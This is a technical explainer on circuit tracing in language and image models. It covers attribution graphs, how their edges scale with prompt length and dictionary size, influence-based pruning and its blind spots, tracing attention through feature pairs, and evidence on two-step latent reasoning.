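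The experiment also covers only one model, so it doesn't measure how connections per feature change with size. If a model with ten times as many units also needed 15% of its possible connections, connections per unit would rise from 7,500 to 75,000. To stay at 7,500, the fraction would have to fall to 1.5%. Removing a large share of the weights therefore prevents quadratic growth only if the remaining share shrinks as the model grows. Repeating the experiment on one-layer models of several sizes would provide some evidence about whether it does.

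### What one layer leaves out

None of the six families connects one transcoder feature to another, because all the features are in the same layer. Nearly two-thirds of the weights don't involve a feature. The experiment is therefore evidence that interference exists and gives a rough idea of its extent, but it includes none of the feature-to-feature interactions that make deep circuits hard to follow.

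Attention is also simpler in a one-layer model. No earlier head or feature can influence where a head attends, so that depends only on tokens and positions. The model therefore can't form the kind of induction head that relies on a head in an earlier layer. In a deeper model, features can affect where a head attends, and each head can respond to pairs of them. Ameisen and colleagues warn that explaining attention through these pairs adds a second set of interactions that grows quadratically with the number of features, beyond the virtual weights between features.

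A single weight is also harder to judge in a deep model. In the one-layer model, a feature acts directly on the output, so the researchers can work out how changing the feature would alter the predictions. In a deep model, the same change passes through later features, which might amplify it, or might remove it if they don't reach their thresholds. Depth could therefore make interference more or less important, and we can't tell which from a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues say their scores don't scale well to the largest models.

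The arithmetic circuit has feature-to-feature connections across many layers, but it covers one narrow task, and Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how many of its connections the model needs. They studied most other behaviour using graphs of single prompts, largely to avoid interference weights.

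## How fast does the graph for a single prompt grow?

At a typical token, only about 88 of the 10 million features in the 18-layer model's largest dictionary are active, so the graph for a single prompt leaves out almost the whole dictionary. The graph can still be very large, because an active feature can affect every active feature in later layers, at the same token or any later one. The number of edges therefore depends on both the length of the prompt and the number of features active at each token.

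### Building the graph

To build an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues first turn the model into a network that is easy to take apart on one particular prompt:

1. They run the model on the prompt and replace each MLP's output with the output of the active transcoder features.
2. They add error nodes. The features reproduce the MLP outputs only approximately, with an average error of about 11.5% for the largest dictionary. The researchers calculate what is missing and add it back as a constant.
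3. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation. Normalisation rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it, by a factor that depends on the stream itself. The researchers record these factors and the attention patterns from the original run, then treat them as fixed numbers.

The added constants guarantee that the resulting network gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.

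The only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation threshold, so a feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each contribution is an edge:

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

w(s → t) = sum of d(s, ℓ) · J(ℓ) e(t), over the layers ℓ from ℓₛ to ℓₜ − 1

- s is the source and t is the target, each of them a feature at a particular token position, in layers ℓₛ and ℓₜ.
- a(s) is the activation of s on this prompt.
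- d(s, ℓ) is the decoder vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and e(t) is the encoder vector of t, as in the formula for virtual weights.
- J(ℓ) is a matrix, the Jacobian of the frozen network. It converts the direction that t reads at its own layer and position into the direction that would have the same effect on t at layer ℓ and the position of s.

J(ℓ) is the sum of all the routes between the two positions through attention heads and the residual stream. Each step through a head multiplies the signal by the head's frozen attention weight and by the matrix that determines what the head copies. If s and t are at the same token, the route that stays in the residual stream contributes the virtual weight (apart from the frozen normalisation). If they are at different tokens, every route passes through at least one attention head.

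For example, suppose t receives input from two features and an error node. One feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, so its edge is 1.2. The other has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.3, so its edge is −0.6. If the error node contributes 0.5, the total is 1.1, and t is active if its threshold is below 1.1.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops at them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the features related to refusal came from.

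### Counting the nodes and edges

Suppose every token has 88 active features, divided evenly over the 17 layers with an MLP, so each layer has about five. Two features at the same token can connect if they are in different layers, which allows 3,644 possible edges within one token. Each pair of tokens allows another 3,644, because the source has to be in the earlier layer as well as at the earlier token. The first token of a prompt therefore adds 3,644 possible edges and the twentieth adds about 73,000, although each adds only 88 feature nodes.

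| Tokens | Feature nodes | Allowed edges between features | Average incoming edges per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 880 | 0.2 million | 228 |
| 20 | 1,760 | 0.8 million | 435 |
| 40 | 3,520 | 3.0 million | 849 |
| 100 | 8,800 | 18 million | 2,091 |
| 1,000 | 88,000 | 1.8 billion | 20,726 |

The graph for a prompt of T tokens, with a active features per token in a dictionary with L layers, can have up to a²(1 − 1/L)/2 × T(T + 1)/2 edges. Doubling either the prompt's length or the number of active features per token roughly quadruples this maximum.

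These calculated figures assume that features divide evenly, which real features won't do. They also leave out edges from error nodes and from the prompt's tokens. If there is one error node per layer and token, those edges would add about 166,000 at 20 tokens. Still, the figures are consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' report that the number of edges can reach the millions even for short prompts. The calculated number passes one million at 23 tokens.

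In the unpruned graph, connections per feature therefore grow with the length of the prompt and depend much less on the size of the dictionary. When the 18-layer model's dictionary grew from 300,000 features to 10 million, the number of possible pairs increased about 1,100-fold, but the number of active features per token stayed roughly the same, so the graph for a given prompt should have stayed about the same size.

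### Do larger models have more active features?

The largest dictionary for Haiku averages 235 active features per token. A 20-token prompt would have 4,700 feature nodes and more than 5 million allowed edges, about seven times as many as in the 18-layer model. The two dictionaries differ in several ways besides the capability of their models, so Haiku's greater capability may not explain the larger graph.

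Haiku's dictionary has three times as many features as the 18-layer model's and almost twice the average error, at 21.7%. The researchers trained Haiku's dictionary on a mixture of pretraining and finetuning data, and the 18-layer model's only on pretraining data. Training penalises a dictionary for having many features active at once. The researchers used the same penalty at every dictionary size for the 18-layer model, but for Haiku they raised it as the dictionary grew, because otherwise the number of active features would have grown too.

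In both models, the researchers aimed for a number of active features in the low hundreds, which early tests had suggested would give interpretable graphs. The number is therefore partly their choice. A dictionary that reproduced Haiku as accurately as the other dictionary reproduces the 18-layer model would probably need more than 235 active features, so the comparison may understate the difference between the models.

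The number of active features per token depends heavily on the dictionary's settings. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. A third of the way through training, fewer than 100 features were active per token, and the number was still falling.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, used a separate transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model that accepts images and text. They fixed the number of active features at 48 per layer, or 1,632 per token. This differs from Draye and colleagues' figure at least partly because the two studies used different types of dictionary. A property that persists through the model can need a new feature in each layer with separate transcoders, but may need only one with a CLT.

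Images also make inputs long. Gemma-3-4B turns each image into 256 tokens, so one image produces about 418,000 active features before any text is added. Unlike text tokens, image tokens can receive information from tokens on either side, which allows about 85 billion edges between these features. Nobody could read such a graph in full, and Yang and colleagues drop edges that have a negligible effect.

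Another way to limit a graph's size is to explain less. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in repeated steps. Each of its graphs explains one feature at one layer, one position and one step. Explaining a whole image would take many such graphs.

### What the graph costs to compute

A single backward pass is enough to find all the edges into a target feature. A backward pass, which is also used to train neural networks, starts from one number and computes how everything earlier in the network affects it. Ameisen and colleagues start from the target feature's encoder vector, with the nonlinear parts frozen, which gives J(ℓ) e(t) for every earlier layer and position at once. They then combine this with the decoder vectors and activations of the active features to get the edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes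 the same procedure for ordinary transcoders, with one backward pass for each target node.

A 20-token prompt in the earlier example needs 1,760 passes to produce about 0.8 million edges. A 40-token prompt needs 3,520 passes and produces about 3 million. Ameisen and colleagues accordingly describe the computation as growing linearly with the number of active features, with the backward passes taking up most of it.

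The number of passes grows linearly with prompt length, but each pass also has to cover a longer prompt, so doubling the length means processing about four times as many tokens. On short prompts the extra tokens may add little time, since a processor can handle many tokens in parallel. If the number of active features doubles while the prompt stays the same length, the work only doubles, although there are four times as many edges.

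Generating attribution graphs took so much compute that Ameisen and colleagues limited their evaluation to 260 prompts. They can also compute only part of a graph. They start from the output, repeatedly choose the features with the largest estimated influence on it, and stop after a set number, counting the unexplored features as errors. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already proposed a search that uses less compute on a similar kind of graph. The search needs only one forward and one backward pass.

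One backward pass finds all of a feature's incoming edges, whether there are 400 or 20,000. A person interpreting each edge would need 50 times as long for 20,000 as for 400, which is one reason researchers prune a graph before they read it.

### Why did the head attend there?

Even a complete graph leaves out part of the computation. An edge from one token to another shows that attention heads carried information between them, but it doesn't show why the heads attended to the first token, because the attention patterns are frozen.

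Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this made their graphs essentially useless. One was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features for "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output. But it doesn't show how the model picked out the earlier "Sally", which is the interesting part of induction.

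The researchers also asked Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for its answer, B, leads back to the letter B and to features active on the text after "(B)", but omits the step where the model identifies 1945 as the right year. Further investigation found three features that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these played a crucial part.

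Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain such cases. A head's attention score for two positions depends on the residual stream at both of them. If x(q) is the stream at the query position, x(k) is the stream at the key position, and W is the product of the head's query and key matrices, then

score = x(q) · W x(k)

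Each stream is approximately a sum of active features, each with an activation a and a direction v. Substituting these sums gives one term for every pair of features:

a(i) × a(j) × [v(i) · W v(j)]

Here i is a feature at the query position and j is a feature at the key position. A positive term raises the score and a negative one lowers it. There are also terms for constants and errors. The terms add up to the score, and the researchers read them in order of size.

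The number of terms grows quickly. If 100 features are active at each position (a round number for illustration), one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, counting each token with itself, so one head has 2.1 million terms. A model with 144 heads, like GPT-2 small, has about 302 million for the same prompt.

A token's score also doesn't fully explain why a head attends to it. The head divides its attention among positions, so it may attend to one token mainly because its scores for the others are low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for those other tokens, including the negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find which terms matter.

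### Finding the heads that matter

An analyst needs to explain only the heads that carry important edges. Finding these heads is difficult in a transcoder graph because an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible chains of heads along it grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. They use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are dictionaries trained to reproduce the residual stream itself. They can then split each edge into a contribution from each head, one from the MLP and one from the residual stream. A head's contribution, which they call its head loading, is

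a(s) × a(t) × [v(t) · O V v(s)] × (attention weight between the two positions)

where V and O are the head's matrices for reading information at the source and writing it at the target. This change has a cost. SAEs leave the MLPs in place, so effects through an MLP are no longer linear, and the edges may be harder to interpret or apply only to the one prompt. The researchers also tried methods that add features for the attention layers, but the errors built up from layer to layer and came to dominate the graphs.

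On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovers both steps of the induction mechanism. First, one set of heads marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt by matching features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". Then another, small set of heads carries "Sally" to the last token. The attention scores of these heads combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle.

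To test this, the researchers chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the "Sally" token in these heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers suspect they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention of all remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

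For the multiple-choice question, the heads generally tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for choosing an option. To test whether the choice depends on the "correct answer" features, the researchers suppressed these features on option B and added them to A or C. They still couldn't fully explain how the model works out that 1945 is correct, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

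A list of edges can miss a step in the computation if it doesn't name the attention heads involved. Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, important edges start from features on the word "banana", but those features don't explain the difference. The answers differ because one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries, the answer changed to "No".

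These examples suggest that only a few types of feature pair matter for a particular score. When the aunt's name is "Mary Sue", for instance, the heads that find "Sue" match "Mary" with "the token after Mary" and, separately, one "name of an aunt or uncle" feature with another. Pairs that mix these two types contribute little. However, Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification. Their case studies describe the strongest pairs but don't establish how many are needed in general, so we can't tell from them whether the number of important pairs per feature grows with model size.

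### Replacing the attention layers

Another approach is to replace attention layers with sparse substitutes, as transcoders do for MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains such a substitute, called Lorsa, for each attention layer. Lorsa is meant to separate behaviours that the original heads mix together, and it yields cleaner versions of known types of head, including induction heads. The 2025 version of the paper combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer transformer and traced induction through a graph in which every layer had a sparse substitute, but the model was too limited to show much else.

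The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since applied this combination to Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Users can generate the graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, as its page *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains. The graphs show attention features as nodes alongside the MLP features. For each attention feature, the site lists the query and key features that contribute most to where it attends, both individually and in pairs.

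The dictionary's name on Neuronpedia includes "16k" and "k64", which by convention means about 16,000 features per layer with 64 active at a time. These features add nodes to the graph. A graph with as many attention features as MLP features has twice as many nodes as one with MLP features alone, and roughly four times as many possible edges, before counting query-key pairs. The larger graph may still be easier to understand, because it separates effects that a transcoder graph combines in a single edge.

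*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also writes a head's computation as a weighted sum over pairs of features, but turns the terms into rules. For example, one rule might be that if the current feature appeared earlier, followed by some other feature, a particular output becomes more likely. An analyst can read such a rule without consulting the separate query and key weights.

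*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the number of connections by training the model further, so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. It compares the result with ordinary GPT-2 on ten pruned attribution graphs. On average, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer links between token positions to account for 90% of the attention effects behind an edge. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the effect, compared with more than forty in the original. However, these simpler graphs explain the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may do the same tasks differently.

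## How are circuit graphs cut to a readable size, and what is lost?

The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, while the simplified diagram of the DAG circuit has only a few groups of features. To produce the diagram, an algorithm removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output, and then the analyst merges similar nodes by hand. Both steps change how many connections per feature remain to be explained, so that number depends partly on the researchers' choices.

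### Measuring a node's influence

Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output through every path in the graph. A node's direct edge to the output isn't enough, because many features act mainly through later ones. The calculation has three steps:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value, so that negative edges count as much as positive ones.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. The results form a matrix A, in which the entry in row t and column s is the share of node t's input that comes from node s.
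3. Add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.

Matrix multiplication takes care of the third step. A contains the paths with one edge, A² those with two edges, and so on. The total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum comes to an end because edges only run forward, so no path can go on forever. The expression on the right gives the same result without listing the paths, so the calculation stays manageable even when their number is exponential.

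The output's row in B lists each node's influence on that output. If the graph has several candidate outputs, the researchers average their rows, weighting each row by the probability of its output.

For example, take a graph with one input node, three features and one output:

- The output receives 0.6 of its input from f2, 0.3 from f3 and 0.1 directly from the input node.
- f2 receives 0.8 from f1 and 0.2 from the input node.
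- f1 and f3 receive everything from the input node.

The influence of f2 is 0.6 and that of f3 is 0.3. Since f1 acts only through f2, its influence is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The input node has four paths to the output. Their strengths are 0.1 (direct), 0.3 (through f3), 0.12 (through f2) and 0.48 (through f1 and f2), which add up to 1.0.

### Choosing where to cut

Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep those at the top until they account for about 80% of the total.

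| Node | Influence | Share of total | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.00 | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| f2 | 0.60 | 25.2% | 67.2% |
| f1 | 0.48 | 20.2% | 87.4% |
| f3 | 0.30 | 12.6% | 100% |

The published pseudocode keeps a node only if the cumulative share, including that node, is no higher than the threshold. At 80%, it keeps the input and f2 but drops f1 and f3. Dropping f1 breaks the longest and strongest path in the graph, which runs from the input through f1 and f2 to the output. At 90%, the rule drops only f3.

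The cut also changes the weights of the remaining edges. After removing nodes, the pseudocode divides each remaining node's inputs by their new total. Removing f1 raises the weight of the edge from the input to f2 from 0.2 to 1. A reader would conclude that f2 depends directly on the prompt, even though 80% of its input came through f1.

*DifFRACT*, the study of circuits in image generators, avoids this with a slightly different rule. It keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches 80%, and this set includes f1. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library that Anthropic released for attribution graphs. The library prunes with Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm, lets users choose the thresholds and handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. Its documentation page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, describes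 a cumulative influence at or above the threshold, which suggests that the library also keeps the node that reaches the threshold.

Which features are kept also depends on whether input nodes are ranked with them. The pseudocode ranks them together, and in this example the input accounts for 42% of the total. If only features counted, f2 and f1 would make up 78% of the total, so even the strict 80% rule would keep f1. *DifFRACT* also ranks input nodes with features, and the input nodes survived in every graph it reports.

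In a graph with hundreds of nodes, the node at the cutoff usually has a tiny share of the influence, so keeping or cutting it matters less. The input can still matter, because it may have a large share in a graph of any size.

The second step removes edges. An edge's score is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence on the output, where the output's own influence is set to 1. An edge that supplies most of its target's input therefore scores low if the target has little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues keep the edges that account for about 98% of the total score.

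After the 90% cut, the small graph has five edges. The edge from f2 to the output scores highest, at 0.86, and the direct edge from the input to the output scores lowest, at 0.14. The 98% threshold keeps all five, because even the lowest-scoring edge has more than 2% of the total score. Large graphs have many edges with negligible scores, so the same threshold can remove most of them.

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose the values by hand, trying to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to interpret.

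### How much remains after pruning

With the default thresholds, pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, though the figures depend on prompt length. Much of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes, because an edge needs a node at both ends. Keeping a tenth of the nodes would leave about a hundredth of the edges if the remaining nodes were as densely connected as the full graph. Dropping weak edges would then reduce the number by a factor of about five. Ameisen and colleagues say that a pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to interpret all at once.

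They use two scores to measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for:

- **Completeness** is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- **Replacement** is the share of influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens without running into an error node.

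The researchers measure what pruning loses by counting removed nodes as errors. In the small graph, the strict 80% cut leaves a completeness of 0.51 and a replacement score of 0.22, while the 90% cut leaves 0.86 and 0.70. Completeness partly counts f2 even when its main source is missing, but the replacement score counts only unbroken paths.

The same difference appears in real graphs before pruning causes any loss. One prompt in the evaluation is "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone". The graph from a cross-layer transcoder scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness is almost the same (0.78), but replacement is only 0.37. An analyst using the second graph could still explain most of the inputs to the important nodes, but would more often fail to trace them back to the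 prompt.

For the acronym prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", Ameisen and colleagues compared four node thresholds:

| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

Removing the first nodes lowers completeness much less than removing later ones. Cutting the acronym circuit from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, while cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. No threshold stands out as giving the circuit's natural size, so it could have 27 nodes or 236, depending on how much of the computation one wants to explain. Comparing circuit sizes between models therefore requires holding completeness fixed.

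### Fewer edges at first, more to read at the end

*DifFRACT* shows that a graph's original size poorly predicts its size after pruning. FLUX.1[schnell], the image generator it studies most closely, processes text and image tokens in separate streams that exchange information through attention. The researchers built 51 graphs that each explain one image-stream feature and 35 that each explain one text-stream feature. They merged all nodes that represented the same feature at different token positions, then pruned with thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. The table gives the median sizes.

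| Stage | Image: nodes | Image: edges | Text: nodes | Text: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 |
| After merging positions | 900 | 272,805 | 1,010 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 16,297 | 493 | 61,240 |

Before pruning, the text graphs have 60% fewer nodes and 10% fewer edges than the image graphs. After pruning, they have 59% more nodes and nearly four times as many edges. If each edge is counted at both ends, dividing the median number of edges by the median number of nodes gives about 105 connections per node for image features and 248 for text features.

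Merging positions already reverses the order. Most of the nodes it removes are error and input nodes, which the original graph repeats at many positions. An image has 1,024 positions, so the repeats make the original image graphs look much larger without adding features that anyone needs to interpret.

Pruning then widens the gap. *DifFRACT* attributes this to influence being concentrated in a small group of features in the image stream and spread more evenly in the text stream. Suppose two features each have 1,000 incoming edges, and an analyst wants to explain 98% of the input to each. If five edges provide 98% of the first feature's input, the analyst has to read only those five. If the second feature's edges are all equally strong, the analyst has to read 980. The raw edge count is therefore a poor guide to how much an analyst has to read. A larger model could have many more possible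 interactions without giving the analyst more connections to read per feature, if influence became more concentrated.

The image graphs are also smaller partly because they explain less. In the pruned graphs, features account for an average of 46% of the input to an image feature and 84% of the input to a text feature. Error nodes account for 30% and 3.5%, respectively. The graphs may therefore be missing some of what an analyst would need to read about the image features.

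The compute budget also affects the size of the pruned graph. The researchers normally stop after 1,000 backward passes and treat any unexplored features as errors. On 30 test targets, raising the budget from 500 passes to 1,500 roughly doubled the average pruned graph, from 317 nodes to 652. The graphs' predictions matched experiments on the model only slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.69 instead of 0.66.

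### Merging nodes into supernodes

A pruned graph usually still has many nodes that do much the same thing, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them into supernodes. They group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar outputs or have similar edges, depending on the mechanism they want to show. They prefer groups whose members promote one another and have effects of the same sign on later nodes.

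Grouping nodes also requires a rule for the edges between groups. The edge from one group to another is a weighted average of the share of input that each member of the target group receives from the source group. Each member's weight is the share of its input that comes from outside its own group. For example, suppose the target group has two members. The first receives 60% of its input from the source group and none from its own group, so its weight is 1. The second receives 10% from the source group and 75% from its own group, so its weight is 0.25. The combined edge is (1 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1) ÷ 1.25 = 0.5, compared with 0.35 for a simple average.

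Choosing which features to group into a supernode involves judgement. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model answers "basketball" with 65% confidence. The researchers put features for "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities into one supernode. They also included features with several unrelated meanings, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". They reason that these features all do the same job on this prompt. Someone studying how the model tells Jordan apart from other celebrities would have to separate these features again.

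Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar edges, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. A LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, proposes selecting the nodes above an influence threshold and measuring how they respond to a set of related prompts. This makes the labelling less dependent on one person's judgement, but it can't recover anything the threshold removed.

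Supernodes are needed partly because dictionaries split a general concept into many specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Individual features also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary could therefore add nodes to a graph even if the model's computation were the same. Counting supernodes can avoid some of this inflation, but the count then depends on how the analyst groups the features.

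The published diagrams are often even simpler. Ameisen and colleagues leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem" in an addition circuit. They deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain on their own. As one remedy, they suggest comparing related prompts and excluding the features active on all of them. Hanna and colleagues' library can also trace the difference between two output tokens' scores, so anything that promotes both equally cancels out.

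### What pruning can hide

Measuring influence by absolute value can make a decisive contribution look unimportant. Suppose a feature receives +10 from one source, −9 from another and +1 from a third, for a total of 2. Their shares of the influence are 50%, 45% and 5%, but removing the third source would halve the total. If the feature's activation threshold were 1.5, the feature would become inactive.

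*DifFRACT* found this kind of competition in FLUX.1[schnell]. When the model is asked to draw a white stop sign, features associated with "stop sign" promote a feature for red, while features for white inhibit it. The promotion often outweighs the inhibition, and the sign comes out red. An influence score shows that both groups of features matter, but an analyst needs the signs and sizes of the edges to see which group has the stronger effect.

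Absolute values can also overstate a node's influence. If a feature promotes the output through one path and inhibits it equally through another, its net effect is zero, but the influence matrix adds the strengths of both paths. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but this would remove the second path and hide the inhibition.

Merging token positions has the opposite problem, because *DifFRACT* adds the edges with their signs. A feature that contributes +3 at one position and −3 at another gets an edge of zero, and pruning may then remove it. The researchers say this doesn't appear to limit the graphs they analysed.

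*DifFRACT* also checked how closely the edges into the explained feature add up to its actual input, apart from constant terms. Pruning raised the average error from 7.9% to 12.4% for image features and from 5.1% to 9.1% for text features. In some graphs the error fell, because removing edges happened to offset contributions that were already missing. *DifFRACT* doesn't count this as a better explanation.

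Features that the model has suppressed are inactive, so they never enter the graph. Ameisen and colleagues look for such features by comparing similar prompts. To study how Haiku recognises people, they compared questions about Michael Jordan with questions about the invented name "Michael Batkin", and considered features that were active on at least one of the two. They also suggest searching for inactive features that would become active if a single other feature were removed.

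*DifFRACT* shows why such links can matter. In the graph for a cat feature, the researchers found a text feature that responds to the word "dog" and has many negative edges. They tested it on 12 scenes with a dog, generating three images of each. Suppressing the dog features produced a cat in 1 of the 36 images, and inverting the effect of the cat-suppressing text feature produced none. Doing both produced a cat in 36% of the images. The strength of the intervention on the dog features also differed between conditions, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the text feature. But it suggests that an explanation of why the model draws a dog and not a cat should include the suppression of the cat features.

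Pruning can also discard many small contributions that matter together. If pruning keeps the tenth of the nodes that account for 80% of the influence, the average removed node has 1/36 the influence of the average kept one. But 50 of the removed nodes might have formed an important supernode. Pruning comes before grouping, so it can remove these nodes one by one before anyone sees what they have in common. Larger dictionaries may make this more likely by splitting the same contribution among more features.

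Other pruning methods also lose parts that work together. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* examines attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how much each connection matters. Attribution patching removed the S-inhibition heads, which help the model avoid repeating the subject's name, when it was used to cut a model down to a very small circuit for identifying indirect objects. The paper's alternative preserves these heads by using the fast estimates only for a generous first selection, then applying a slower method that optimises which connections to keep.

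### Does influence predict what the model does?

The main argument for pruning by influence is that influence scores predict the effects of interventions on the model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature separately, removing its contribution, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the change better than the strength of a feature's direct edge to the output, and direct edge strength predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports counting all paths, since a score based only on direct edges would miss features that act through others.

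They also tested predictions of one feature's influence on another. The rank correlation between the predicted influence and the effect of ablating the earlier feature was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs identically. Relatively few pairs had a low predicted influence but a large effect. These would be the worst cases for pruning, because the algorithm would discard connections the model depends on.

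*DifFRACT* ran a similar test on the 30 most influential features in each of its 86 graphs. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. The strongest connections generally had the largest effects, but weaker connections with the same predicted influence could differ tenfold or more in actual effect. The ranking is therefore more reliable for the strongest connections than for those near the cutoff for keeping a connection.

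An ablation can also have a small effect because the model compensates for it. Ameisen and colleagues note that previously inactive features may become active and dampen the change, in which case the ablation understates the ablated feature's original effect. Both studies also ablated one feature at a time, so, as with the one-layer model's weights, their results don't measure how well the model would work without all the pruned features at once.

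## Do longer chains of computation make explanation harder?

To complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would place Dallas in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model might take the same two steps, or might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used an attribution graph to find out what Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it answers "Austin".

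### A two-step answer and its shortcut

In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" promote a group for saying the name of a capital. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group then both promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does take two steps, and that a shortcut that skips the Texas step works alongside them.

They tested this by suppressing one group at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged.

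The most informative test replaced the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce that answer, so the second step must use the features for the state. The test doesn't show how much the direct and two-step routes each contribute to the normal answer, because the researchers set the suppressed features to a negative multiple of their usual activity.

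The swap also suggests that an analyst can reuse an explanation of a link. The step from state to capital worked on features from another prompt, so someone who has understood it for Dallas doesn't have to start again for Oakland. But when Lindsey and colleagues swapped in places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

The steps of a chain can also take place at different tokens. Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line, features for the rhyme promoted features for "rabbit" and "habit". These later promoted "rabbit" as the last word. Changing the planned word had an effect only when the change was made at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

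### How many steps fit into one pass?

A transformer makes one run through all its layers, called a forward pass, for each token it produces. A model that writes out its reasoning gets another pass with every token. If it writes nothing down, it has to do all its reasoning in the passes it makes before the answer. Researchers call this latent multi-hop reasoning, and each hop is usually one fact the model has to look up.

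Early results were mixed. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) tested 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. For up to 23% of the types, it found strong evidence of a two-step route, meaning it appeared in more than 80% of cases. The study counted a two-step route even if another route had more influence on the answer, so these figures don't measure how often the answer depended on two steps.

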